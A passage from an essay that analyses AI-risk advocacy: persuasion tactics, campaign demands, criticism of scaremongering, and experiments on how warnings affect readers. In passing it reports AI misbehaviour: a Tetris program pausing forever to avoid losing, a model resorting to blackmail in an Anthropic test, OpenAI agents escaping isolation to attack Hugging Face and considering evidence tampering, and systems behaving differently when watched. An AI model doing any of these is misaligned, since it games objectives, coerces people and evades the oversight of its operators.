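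But the footnote weakens the claim about death. Viewers who remembered burning cities should have found the film a stronger reminder of their own mortality, giving them more reason to turn away. If they became active instead, the trouble with AI warnings is more likely to be that the danger seems abstract or unbelievable. A filmmaker can address that, but her job would be harder than making *The Day After*, because she would have to convince viewers that the disaster was possible before she could make them feel it.

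### The AI Safety Arguments Competition

Fear can also distort people's sense of how large a risk is. In one experiment, people would pay only slightly more to avoid a 99% chance of a painful electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance. The odds mattered much more to them when the penalty was losing money. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. A writer who makes extinction vivid enough may therefore get much the same reaction whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in two, which makes it easy for her to mislead readers.

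People worried about AI debated that power in 2022, when the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. The organisers wanted lines that would persuade policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers, few of whom had time to read a book on the subject.

One critic replied that the contest paid people to be convincing rather than right. It rewarded arguments for only one side and asked for one-liners, which are too short for qualifications. He accepted that the contest might be worth holding anyway, but he complained because he wanted such contests to carry a mild stigma, so that people would not run them lightly.

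Defenders said that the purpose was to spread a conclusion already reached, and that every movement has people who write its slogans. They argued that if the world was in danger and careful argument had persuaded no one, refusing to use rhetoric would be irrational. Another critic answered that movements also expel their dissidents, so a practice isn't justified just because other movements do it. Someone proposed also paying for the best arguments against AI risk, which might impress sceptics. The objection was that the organisers would be buying slogans for their opponents.

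The entries support both sides. One told policymakers that experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 10–20% on average, with a question mark after the figure. The writer evidently wasn't sure it was right, but the figure was impressive, and someone quoting it in a speech could easily leave out the question mark. Another entry contrasted how hard it is to get uranium with how easy it is to download AI software, but ignored the enormous number of chips that a leading model requires.

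Other entries were short without being misleading. One described a program that learned to play *Tetris* and paused the game indefinitely when it was about to lose. The program followed its instructions but did something its makers had not wanted, so the story illustrates the central idea of loss of control in a form that anyone can repeat. It doesn't show that a more powerful system would be dangerous, but it wasn't presented as evidence of that. One participant had suggested that the organisers ask for fast, memorable explanations rather than persuasion, and the story would have suited those rules too.

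Trippenbach and colleagues raise a similar problem with true stories. They describe the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner can avoid leaving a false impression with a true story by saying how often such harm happens, or by admitting that nobody knows.

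### The argument about The Terminator

Almost everyone has heard of *The Terminator*, so writers can use it to convey the idea of dangerous AI in two words. Many people in AI safety wish they would avoid the comparison. On a podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper rejected it and suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris instead.

Defenders of the film point out that it shows what people who fear loss of control are worried about, a machine turning on its makers. In the story, the computer Skynet launches a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off, which resembles the resistance to shutdown that researchers describe. One person who often explains AI risk reported that listeners easily set aside the time travel and the robots, and that the film made the danger feel real to them. Comparing AI to a cigarette company, by contrast, may not give people anything to picture.

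The film is misleading about almost everything that follows. In it, the danger comes from metal soldiers, but a dangerous AI system might need only an internet connection. It also shows people fighting back and sometimes winning, whereas those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think there would be no war. A viewer could reasonably conclude that keeping AI out of robots would solve the problem. Engineers and officials may also suspect that anyone who mentions the film got their worries about AI from it.

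Comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* works best as a reply to a reader who has already brought up the film. The writer can correct the reader's picture in one sentence by saying that the part about the off switch is a real concern and the robots are not. Opening an article with the film makes readers think of robots, and those who stop after the headline won't see the correction.

### Advice on sounding reasonable

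The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to begin with values they share with their listener, such as wanting technology to work as intended. It also recommends avoiding jargon and exaggeration, admitting what you don't know and listening before you explain. Someone who fears unemployment, for example, may really be afraid of losing control over her life, which leads naturally to talking about humanity losing control.

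The guide also warns that people who hear only about the danger will feel hopeless. It recommends telling them that governments have begun to test models and that they can write to their representatives. This is close to what the extended parallel process model implies, which is that a warning should present a threat and then show people that they can do something effective about it.

A careless comparison can also take away hope. Some writers compare humanity facing AI to Native Americans when European settlers arrived. This comparison conveys the danger of meeting a stronger power, but it puts readers in the position of people whose choices could not have saved them. Like the 2014 comparison with aliens, it leaves out that people can decide not to build AI.

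This advice can be hard to follow. The Center for AI Safety's list of "real incidents" includes AI systems blackmailing people despite their safety training. The best-known case, which Drew Spartz put in a video, was a test set up by Anthropic researchers. It is worth telling people about, but a listener who later learns that nobody was really blackmailed may wonder what else the speaker exaggerated. Hopeful claims need the same care. Someone who hears that OpenAI has agreed to government evaluations could point out that its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

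### The charge of scaremongering

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, thinks the warnings do harm. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he reported that some high-school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and did not want to be part of that. The students were taking courses from a company his fund had invested in, and he gave no figures. Even if many students feel this way, their apprehension is a harm only if they are wrong about the danger.

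He also complained that arguments for extinction are too vague to refute. He wrote that he can't prove AI won't kill everyone, just as he can't prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract aliens who wipe us out. This is a fair criticism of an op-ed that says only that something terrible could happen, but it is less fair to Yudkowsky's article, which gives a sequence of steps that a critic can attack one at a time.

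In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Ng accused organisations of surveying the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. He wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. When a British group found that messages about extinction did not work and that those about warfare and the environment did better, he expected a flood of warnings about both topics.

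This criticism applies to anyone who tests messages and uses the one that does best, and it is partly right. A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly talk about jobs to people who care about jobs. But if she doesn't much care about jobs and hopes the resulting law will slow down superintelligence, she is hiding her reasons from the people she wants to recruit, who may feel used when they find out.

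Ng's example of the damage is nuclear power. He argues that oil companies spent years making people afraid of it, and that the plants nobody built as a result would have prevented millions of early deaths from air pollution. This is an awkward reply for campaigners, who often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Too much fear of a technology can kill people, even if the deaths are hard to count. However, construction costs and real accidents also held nuclear power back. The example shows that a society can fear the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that fear of AI is misplaced, and if Yudkowsky is right, too little fear of AI would do far more harm than too much.

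In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng argued that well-informed people have incentives to predict disaster. They may, but someone who invests in AI companies has an incentive to play down the risk. Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

### Rewriting one sentence

Here is a sentence of the kind that appears in many op-eds:

"Scientists agree that AI will wipe out humanity within a few years unless we stop it."

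Scientists disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction. Even the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction described it only as a risk and gave no date. A writer who presents extinction as certain, or predicts when it will happen, will lose the trust of readers who know this and mislead the rest.

The obvious correction is "Some experts believe that AI may pose a risk of human extinction at some point", which is true and easy to forget. A better one replaces the exaggeration with a fact that is alarming by itself:

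In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies have built more powerful AI since.

A reader can check both sentences in a few minutes. They contain no forecast, so they will still be true if the danger turns out to be smaller than the signatories feared. The executives might reply that careful companies should stay at the front of the field, and a fair writer would include that reply later in the piece. The reader still learns that the people building the technology have warned about it, and can see why that matters without a description of a ruined city.

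## What readers are asked to do

A reader can know that the heads of three AI companies signed a warning about extinction and still not know what to do about it. Campaigners' requests have ranged from buying a cinema ticket to risking arrest. Fewer people take the more demanding actions, but politicians can learn more from those actions about how much the participants care.

### From a cinema ticket to a blockade

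The least demanding request is to talk about the danger. MIRI's *Take Action* page encourages many conversations among people at every level of technical knowledge. In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI asked supporters to see *The AI Doc*, a new documentary, on its opening weekend and to bring friends and family, because strong early sales lead more cinemas to show a film. MIRI did not make the film, though two of its staff appear in it. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* reports the film team's count of around 80,000 tickets sold in the first ten days.

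Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* invites viewers to join a "Human Movement" with seven principles, and the film's own website offers a newsletter. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie* reported that 6,948 people had signed up for the newsletter while the film was new. Signing up is a small commitment, and although ticket sales don't show what viewers did next, most people who buy a ticket probably do nothing more.

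Campaigners who ask thousands of people to spread a message also can't check what those people write. Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development*, an open letter that had 133 signatures, was written by someone who admits to not being an AI expert. It calls for an international halt and cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but mistakenly places Sam Altman at Anthropic, his main competitor.

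Writing to a representative takes more effort than signing a letter, and ControlAI has an online tool to make it easier. The group reports that it helps tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. It attributes the British support partly to the thousands of messages lawmakers received. But ControlAI says it has also briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, so it is hard to know whether the messages or the meetings persuaded the supporters. Lawmakers also risk much less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law that AI companies oppose.

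Voting on the issue takes no extra time, but a voter has to care about AI more than she cares about a candidate's position on taxes or rent. She also needs candidates who disagree about it. She can simply ask them whether they support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The podcast host Liron Shapira cites the bill in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and argued that "it can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Some advocates also spend money on elections, as the industry does. A Transformer reader warned in a comment that spending it on contested primaries can alienate potential allies, who dislike anyone trying to buy a candidate.

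Marches have been small. Transformer estimated that a March 2026 protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI.

MIRI now asks people to pledge to march in Washington, but the march will take place only if 100,000 others do the same. People who would be embarrassed to join a small protest can therefore sign up without that risk. The target is about 500 times the upper estimate of the San Francisco crowd, so the march may never happen. If it does, politicians will find it much harder to ignore than a petition of the same size.

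The most demanding request came from Stop AI, which announced a peaceful sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's office for 21 October 2024. Its members expected the police to arrest them and planned to return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had used it with mixed results. The organisers hoped that if they won, they could keep blocking AI companies' doors legally.

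Stop AI's press release put the probability that human-level AI would cause extinction above 99%. A critic told the organisers that only a fringe minority accepted that figure, even among people worried about AI, and that many readers would notice nothing else. Someone else replied that climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion had succeeded despite disagreeing with experts. An organiser had already admitted that the release's range for expert opinion, 14–30%, wrongly combined results from two surveys. A mistake like that may matter less to newspaper readers than in court, where people who plead necessity have to defend their claims.

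### What the requests would change

The same letter to a senator can ask for very different laws. Most campaigners ask for one or more of these:

- **Tests and reports.** Companies would have to let the government see what their systems can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a call by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, for companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, have proposed an AI Risk Evaluation Act.
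- **A conditional pause.** Each company would promise to stop if all the others did. Protesters asked for this outside Anthropic's office.
- **An international pause.** Governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced systems everywhere. MIRI asks its supporters to write to their representatives about this.
- **A ban on superintelligence.** ControlAI wants to prevent anyone from building it, while companies could presumably continue to sell less powerful AI.

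Tests and reports are easy to support because people don't have to believe in superintelligence to want them. But the government would learn from a report only that a company is close to building a dangerous system. Someone who believes such a system would kill everyone will also want to know what the government would do next.

A ban on superintelligence is easier to call for than to write into law. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or country, but inspectors would have to recognise it before it existed, when even its developers might not know how capable it would become. A workable ban would therefore probably limit something officials can measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training, and could closely resemble a pause.

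MIRI argued in 2024 that proposing measures helps even if they aren't universally popular, because it brings them into the range of policies people are willing to discuss. A senator who gets a hundred letters asking for a worldwide ban may not support one, but might find mandatory testing moderate by comparison. The senator could also decide the writers are cranks and ignore their more modest requests too.

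People who are equally worried about AI may want different laws. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks AI would have about an even chance of taking over if people built it as fast and as easily as they could. Yet *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a more gradual programme than a permanent ban. Christiano would probably slow development now, until people have the security, rules and risk management to slow it more sharply when it matters. He recommends transparency, shared safety standards and coordination between countries. He also explains why it would be harder than it sounds to "just shut it down" once a system had escaped control, which is a reason to prepare in advance. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for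 himself.

### Why a conditional pause is hard to rally around

A conditional pause is easier to defend than a pause by one company because it avoids the most common objection, that a less careful competitor would carry on. A chief executive who promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing unless they do. If she refuses to promise even that, she can no longer blame her competitors for the race.

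Promises that bind only one company are also fragile. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. It dropped the commitment in 2026, arguing that a pause made no sense if its rivals kept developing AI. MIRI rightly presents this as a broken promise, but it is also evidence that companies won't keep such promises for long unless their competitors make them too.

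Transformer argues that a request for chief executives to "commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too" can attract only a limited number of people to a protest. Because the pledge is conditional, every company could agree to it, point to the others and continue as before, and the marchers wouldn't know whom to blame. It would also be hard to explain on a placard how the companies would check on each other.

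MIRI's pledge to march also has a condition, but this one should make recruitment easier, because the 100,000 threshold means that no one who signs will have to march alone. A condition on the pause lets executives know that their companies won't fall behind, which most marchers don't worry about.

Asking for an international pause avoids part of this problem. A treaty that binds every major country already includes the condition that nobody has to stop alone, so a campaigner can say "stop the race everywhere". PauseAI tells its members to present the issue as humanity against AI, not the United States against China, which suits such a demand. But the reader's own government can't grant the request by itself. According to Transformer, a treaty looks relatively unattainable, given the companies' money and the damage President Trump has done to American influence abroad.

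### MIRI's "Do not accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI started a campaign with the agency Don't Panic, built around a short film and a website, donotaccept.ai. It planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. On the website, MIRI's *Do not accept*, the institute imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading them. It lists what AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for:

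- their AI systems are already escaping control;
- nobody understands how the systems work;
- the companies keep breaking their safety commitments;
- the technology "will very likely kill everyone";
- the companies can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each item. It is meant to provoke partly fear, but also resentment that other people made a decision without asking. MIRI's chief executive said that the public "never agreed to the risks". Almost everyone has clicked "accept" on a contract they hadn't read, so the comparison needs no explanation. Readers don't have to understand AI to dislike being signed up for something.

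The evidence on the website varies in strength. For the first item, MIRI describes OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026, in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated joined an attack on Hugging Face. One in five agents showed interest in tampering with evidence. This is strong evidence that a company's systems did things the company had not intended, although it may not meet Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control. The first evidence for the fourth item is the 2023 statement on extinction, which doesn't support "very likely" because it gives no probability.

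Visitors can then add their names under the words "Tell AI companies: we do not accept these terms." The comparison with a contract fails here, because someone who rejects an app's terms can do without the app, but she can't opt out of a superintelligence by clicking a button. The message is also addressed to the companies, although MIRI wants governments to stop them. The form collects an email address and a town, so MIRI could later ask the same people to write to their representatives, which may be more useful than the list of names.

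The film drew criticism from people who share MIRI's concerns. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) praised MIRI for investing in public campaigns but doubted that this one would convince anyone new. MIRI never defines superintelligence, and viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love but doesn't explain why.

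According to rcc, an emotional appeal normally tells people that something is happening, makes them feel bad about it and asks them to help stop it. This film makes viewers feel bad about human extinction and then asks them to oppose superintelligence, without connecting the two. Almost everyone already thinks extinction would be bad, so the emotion does very little to persuade viewers of what they doubt, which is that superintelligence could cause it. They would have to visit the website for that argument, and the film gives them little reason to.

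Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies, and that films like *The Terminator* have introduced them to the idea that AI could kill everyone. He thought many people respond better when a campaign starts with emotion and explains later. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one that few people care about. He added that the attack on Hugging Face had been in the news, so an advertisement could remind viewers of something they had already heard about.

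rcc answered that people's idea of AI comes mostly from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, which makes *The Terminator* seem very far away. This is the better argument where extinction is concerned. Someone who distrusts AI companies may readily believe that they are greedy or careless, but still not see how a chatbot could kill her. Distrust may be enough to get a signature, though, since she only has to agree that the companies shouldn't decide alone. All of this is guesswork by people who already know the arguments, and showing the film to a few hundred strangers would be a better test.

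### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, where police arrested him. The attack injured no one. Authorities told reporters that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

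Officers said they found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". According to Local News Matters, federal authorities allege that the document called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026) reports that the document also discussed the "impending extinction" of humanity.

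He pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he could be sentenced to 19 years to life on the state charges. He also faces federal charges over the explosive and an unregistered firearm. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis and had publicly supported "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. The judge ordered a mental health evaluation at the lawyer's request.

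He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer found social media users outside AI safety, many posting under their full names, who joked about the attack or asked where they could contribute to bail.

Some think people who issue extreme warnings share responsibility for the attack. If you tell people that a few companies will probably kill everyone and that nobody in power is stopping them, a young man may conclude that burning down an office is the lesser evil, even if nobody recommends violence. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable, because experts on extinction raised the alarm before building a political movement in which frightened people could do something useful.

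Others think the blame belongs with the attacker. Transformer points out that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Altman's reaction also makes it hard to blame the warnings alone. SFist reports that he suggested a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a part. But he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and he signed the statement on extinction himself in 2023, so if telling the public that AI might kill everyone is irresponsible, he bears some of the responsibility.

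One attack by a man who may have been seriously ill can't show whether warnings make violence more common. The comparison with climate change is also less reassuring than it looks, because a handful of well-known people run the leading AI companies, while millions of companies and drivers burn fossil fuels. A writer who believes the danger is real has good reason to say so even if a few readers might react violently, but she can avoid treating named executives as the whole problem and explain, as Yudkowsky has, why an attack wouldn't work.

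### The case for a wider coalition

Transformer's remedy is a lawful movement for angry people to join, which would have to include far more than those who fear superintelligence. The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, the teenage son spends hours with ChatGPT, and his older sister is thinking of leaving university to work in construction. None of these worries is about extinction, but John Sherman believes campaigners should approach people who have them, because these "side roads" will get campaigners to their goal faster than the argument they have been making.

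Alex McCoy of Humans First sees problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as symptoms, and the disease as a small group of investors and executives who hold enormous power and answer to nobody. He thinks that a cause without allies will never match the industry's money, and that people who are already suffering from AI will fight hardest. Noah Wilson reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that companies earn more by going faster and won't slow down voluntarily, so only a mass movement can force governments to intervene.

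One objection is that these problems are different from loss of control. A reader commenting on the Transformer article argued that unemployment is a matter for economic policy and that an AI system acting against its overseers is not a more extreme form of losing your job. A government could pay generous benefits to everyone who lost a job to AI and still allow a company to build an AI system it couldn't control. The reader also found it odd to put "the most impacted" first when extinction would affect everyone equally.

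PauseAI presents existing harms, such as deepfakes and job losses, as problems that will get worse as AI improves. That link is reasonable if the remedy is to slow AI down, but weak if the people harmed would be satisfied with compensation or a law against deepfakes.

Another reader feared that the coalition would split the issue along party lines. Conservatives who see AI safety alongside unions, racial justice and anger at billionaires may assume it is another left-wing cause. The reader argued that a purely left-wing movement can't influence a right-wing administration. Warnings about extinction, or about a future in which people live on government payments and can't improve their lives through work, could appeal strongly to Trump's supporters if campaigners used those supporters' own terms.

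This is a fair warning, but some campaigners have already recruited from both left and right. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Their agreement may not last once they have to choose a law, because the declaration's priorities include aims that few people in either party would object to, such as keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable.

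Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple who have spent their careers in Republican politics, recruit conservatives, parents and religious leaders. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, they told Shapira that incremental laws and protests against data centres build the coalition that will eventually regulate superintelligence. Shapira doubted that this would happen quickly enough.

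His objection is difficult to answer if Christiano is right that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. A data centre blocked by one town may only move to another, and local opposition could take years to produce a national law. But a small group demanding an immediate ban has no obvious way to get one through Congress either, and neighbours who met while opposing a data centre will at least have contacts for later campaigns.

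## Experiments on what reading a warning does

MIRI could test whether its "Do not accept" film convinces anyone by showing it to strangers, but the result would depend on how it ran the test. If, before and after the film, it asked 300 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction, a rise in the average answer from 10% to 15% would not prove that the film had persuaded them. Viewers can easily guess that anyone who shows them a film about extinction hopes to worry them, and some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. Others will never have considered the question, and may pick a different number the second time because they have had ten minutes to think.

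A comparison group helps to separate these explanations. The researcher tosses a coin for each person, showing them the film if it lands heads and something else if it lands tails. With a few hundred people, this makes the two groups roughly alike in age, politics and existing worries about AI, as well as in anything the researcher didn't think to ask about. Both groups then answer the same questions after the same interval. If the average answer rises from 10% to 15% among people who saw the film and from 10% to 13% among those who didn't, the film accounts for about two of the five percentage points.

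A calm film about AI would be a better choice for the comparison group than a film about gardening. If the group watches the gardening film, only the people who saw MIRI's film will suspect that the researcher wants them to worry about AI. Even so, an alarming film will always reveal more than a calm one about what its makers want.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present-day harms?

Like the critics of the 2023 pause letter, some researchers object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, and that the distraction suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present-day harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

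Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person saw either five headlines with a short opening text or no headlines. One set of headlines was about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present-day harms, and a third about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. They also preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

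People then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that could plausibly be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
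| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present-day harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present-day harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take the danger of extinction a little more seriously. The effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not moving. That is a reasonable effect for five headlines, but on a ten-point version of the same question in June, the effect was only 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction.

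The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction. In February the extinction headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present-day harms, perhaps because reading that AI could end the world makes people more suspicious of it in general. The critics' best evidence is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after the correction (p = 0.051). But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in June with a larger sample, the rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from their published figures puts the true effect in June between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely.

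The correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses. If you test 20 effects that don't exist, you should expect one to look significant by chance.

Even after reading about extinction, people considered present-day harms more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is surprising given that one is human extinction. Some may have found extinction too improbable to take the question literally.

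Critics could fairly reply that they were also worried about newspapers, lawmakers and research budgets. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything at once, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The experiments don't address that competition. They also don't cover years of repeated coverage, since each person saw five headlines and answered straight away. Still, plausibility is no longer enough to support the claim that warnings about extinction make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs.

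Hoes and Gilardi also invited some people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article focuses on the ratings, so it doesn't establish whether a frightening headline leads anyone to act.

### Ninety-seven readers of bad news

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned each of them one of five article packets, each seven or eight pages long. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

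Four of the packets were neutral explanations of AI. The researchers added a fifth, called "Doomsday", to check that one reading session could change people's views at all. It was read by 97 people and contained extracts from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of the test in which its chatbot resorted to blackmail. It also included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

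The 97 readers came to view AI's impact on society more negatively and to trust safety testing less. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data would be under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times out of ten. The chance of that is about 4.4% for a fair coin and about 30% for a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time, so the Bayes factor is roughly 7 (30 divided by 4.4) in favour of the weighted coin.

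If only one coin in a hundred is weighted, the chance that yours is weighted is still only 6 or 7% after those eight heads. A Bayes factor measures how far the evidence should shift your opinion, so your conclusion also depends on what you believed beforehand. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there was no effect.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare the hypothesis that the average answer changed with the hypothesis that it stayed the same. They treated a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence of a change, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for AI's impact on society and 36.87 for safety testing. For loss of control it was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

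The figure of 147,324 means that the answers almost certainly changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, which averaged 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It also doesn't show whether participants were persuaded or wanted to please the researcher, because either would change the answers.

For this packet, the researchers only compared readers' answers before and after reading it. But they also published averages for readers of the four neutral packets, who can serve as a rough comparison group. The table shows the average change on five-point scales.

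| Question | Catastrophe articles | Neutral packets | Same wording before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | Yes |
| Does safety testing work? | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | No |
| Could humans lose control of AI? | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | No |

The comparison with people who read neutral articles strengthens the results on society and safety testing. Those people became slightly more positive about both, so the gap between them and the readers of the catastrophe articles was about half a point.

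It also changes how to interpret the loss-of-control result. The catastrophe articles may well have increased people's worry about losing control, even though their readers' measured worry fell slightly. The researchers used different statements before and after. Beforehand they asked, for instance, whether humans might rely too much on AI for important decisions, which is easy to agree with. Afterwards they asked whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read about catastrophe.

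That remains tentative, because Hou and colleagues did not plan this comparison and the gap varies a good deal between packets. It is smallest for the two neutral packets about language models, where people read that nobody fully understands how these models work, and one of the later statements was about the same point.

Some of the 97 readers were probably telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But if the readers had only wanted to sound alarmed, they would probably also have predicted that AI would replace more human workers, since the article about Hinton mentioned lost jobs. The evidence favoured no change in that prediction over a change by a factor of about 7.

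The drop in trust in safety testing is awkward for the many campaigners who ask for mandatory tests, because research on fear appeals suggests that people are more likely to act if they think the remedy works. The packet warned that an AI system might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, which gives readers less reason to ask their senators for more tests. Writers who want tests should explain how they could catch a system that behaves differently when watched.

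Campaigners can't cite this result as evidence that comparing AI to nuclear weapons works. The packet also described a Soviet officer who prevented a nuclear launch, a chatbot that posted offensive messages, Hinton's regret about his life's work and a threat to reveal an executive's affair. Any of these could have affected readers more than the sentence about nuclear weapons did.

When Hou and colleagues combined the neutral packets from the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made no clear difference to any of the 13 outcomes, and for 12 of them the evidence favoured no difference. Calling an AI system an "attacker" is still misleading, but such wording may matter less than critics fear, at least in a calm article that someone reads once.

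### The argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a much more casual survey, which the researchers call "small and scrappy". They asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. About 570 people took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

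In the main round, 20% of people (100) raised their estimate, 15% (75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had done nothing and those who changed their answer had moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 7% of the time. The arguments may have persuaded a few people, but the survey is only weak evidence that they did.

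One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it ranked only ninth at raising their estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments.

When a study uses a dummy argument instead of a comparison group that reads nothing, everyone reads something presented as an argument for danger and has the same chance to guess what the researcher is after. If a real argument does no better than the dummy about music, its success probably owes little to its content. Without the dummy, the researchers could have reported that the public found all their arguments moderately compelling, with average ratings between 2 and 3, and nobody would have known that an irrelevant paragraph would score just as well.

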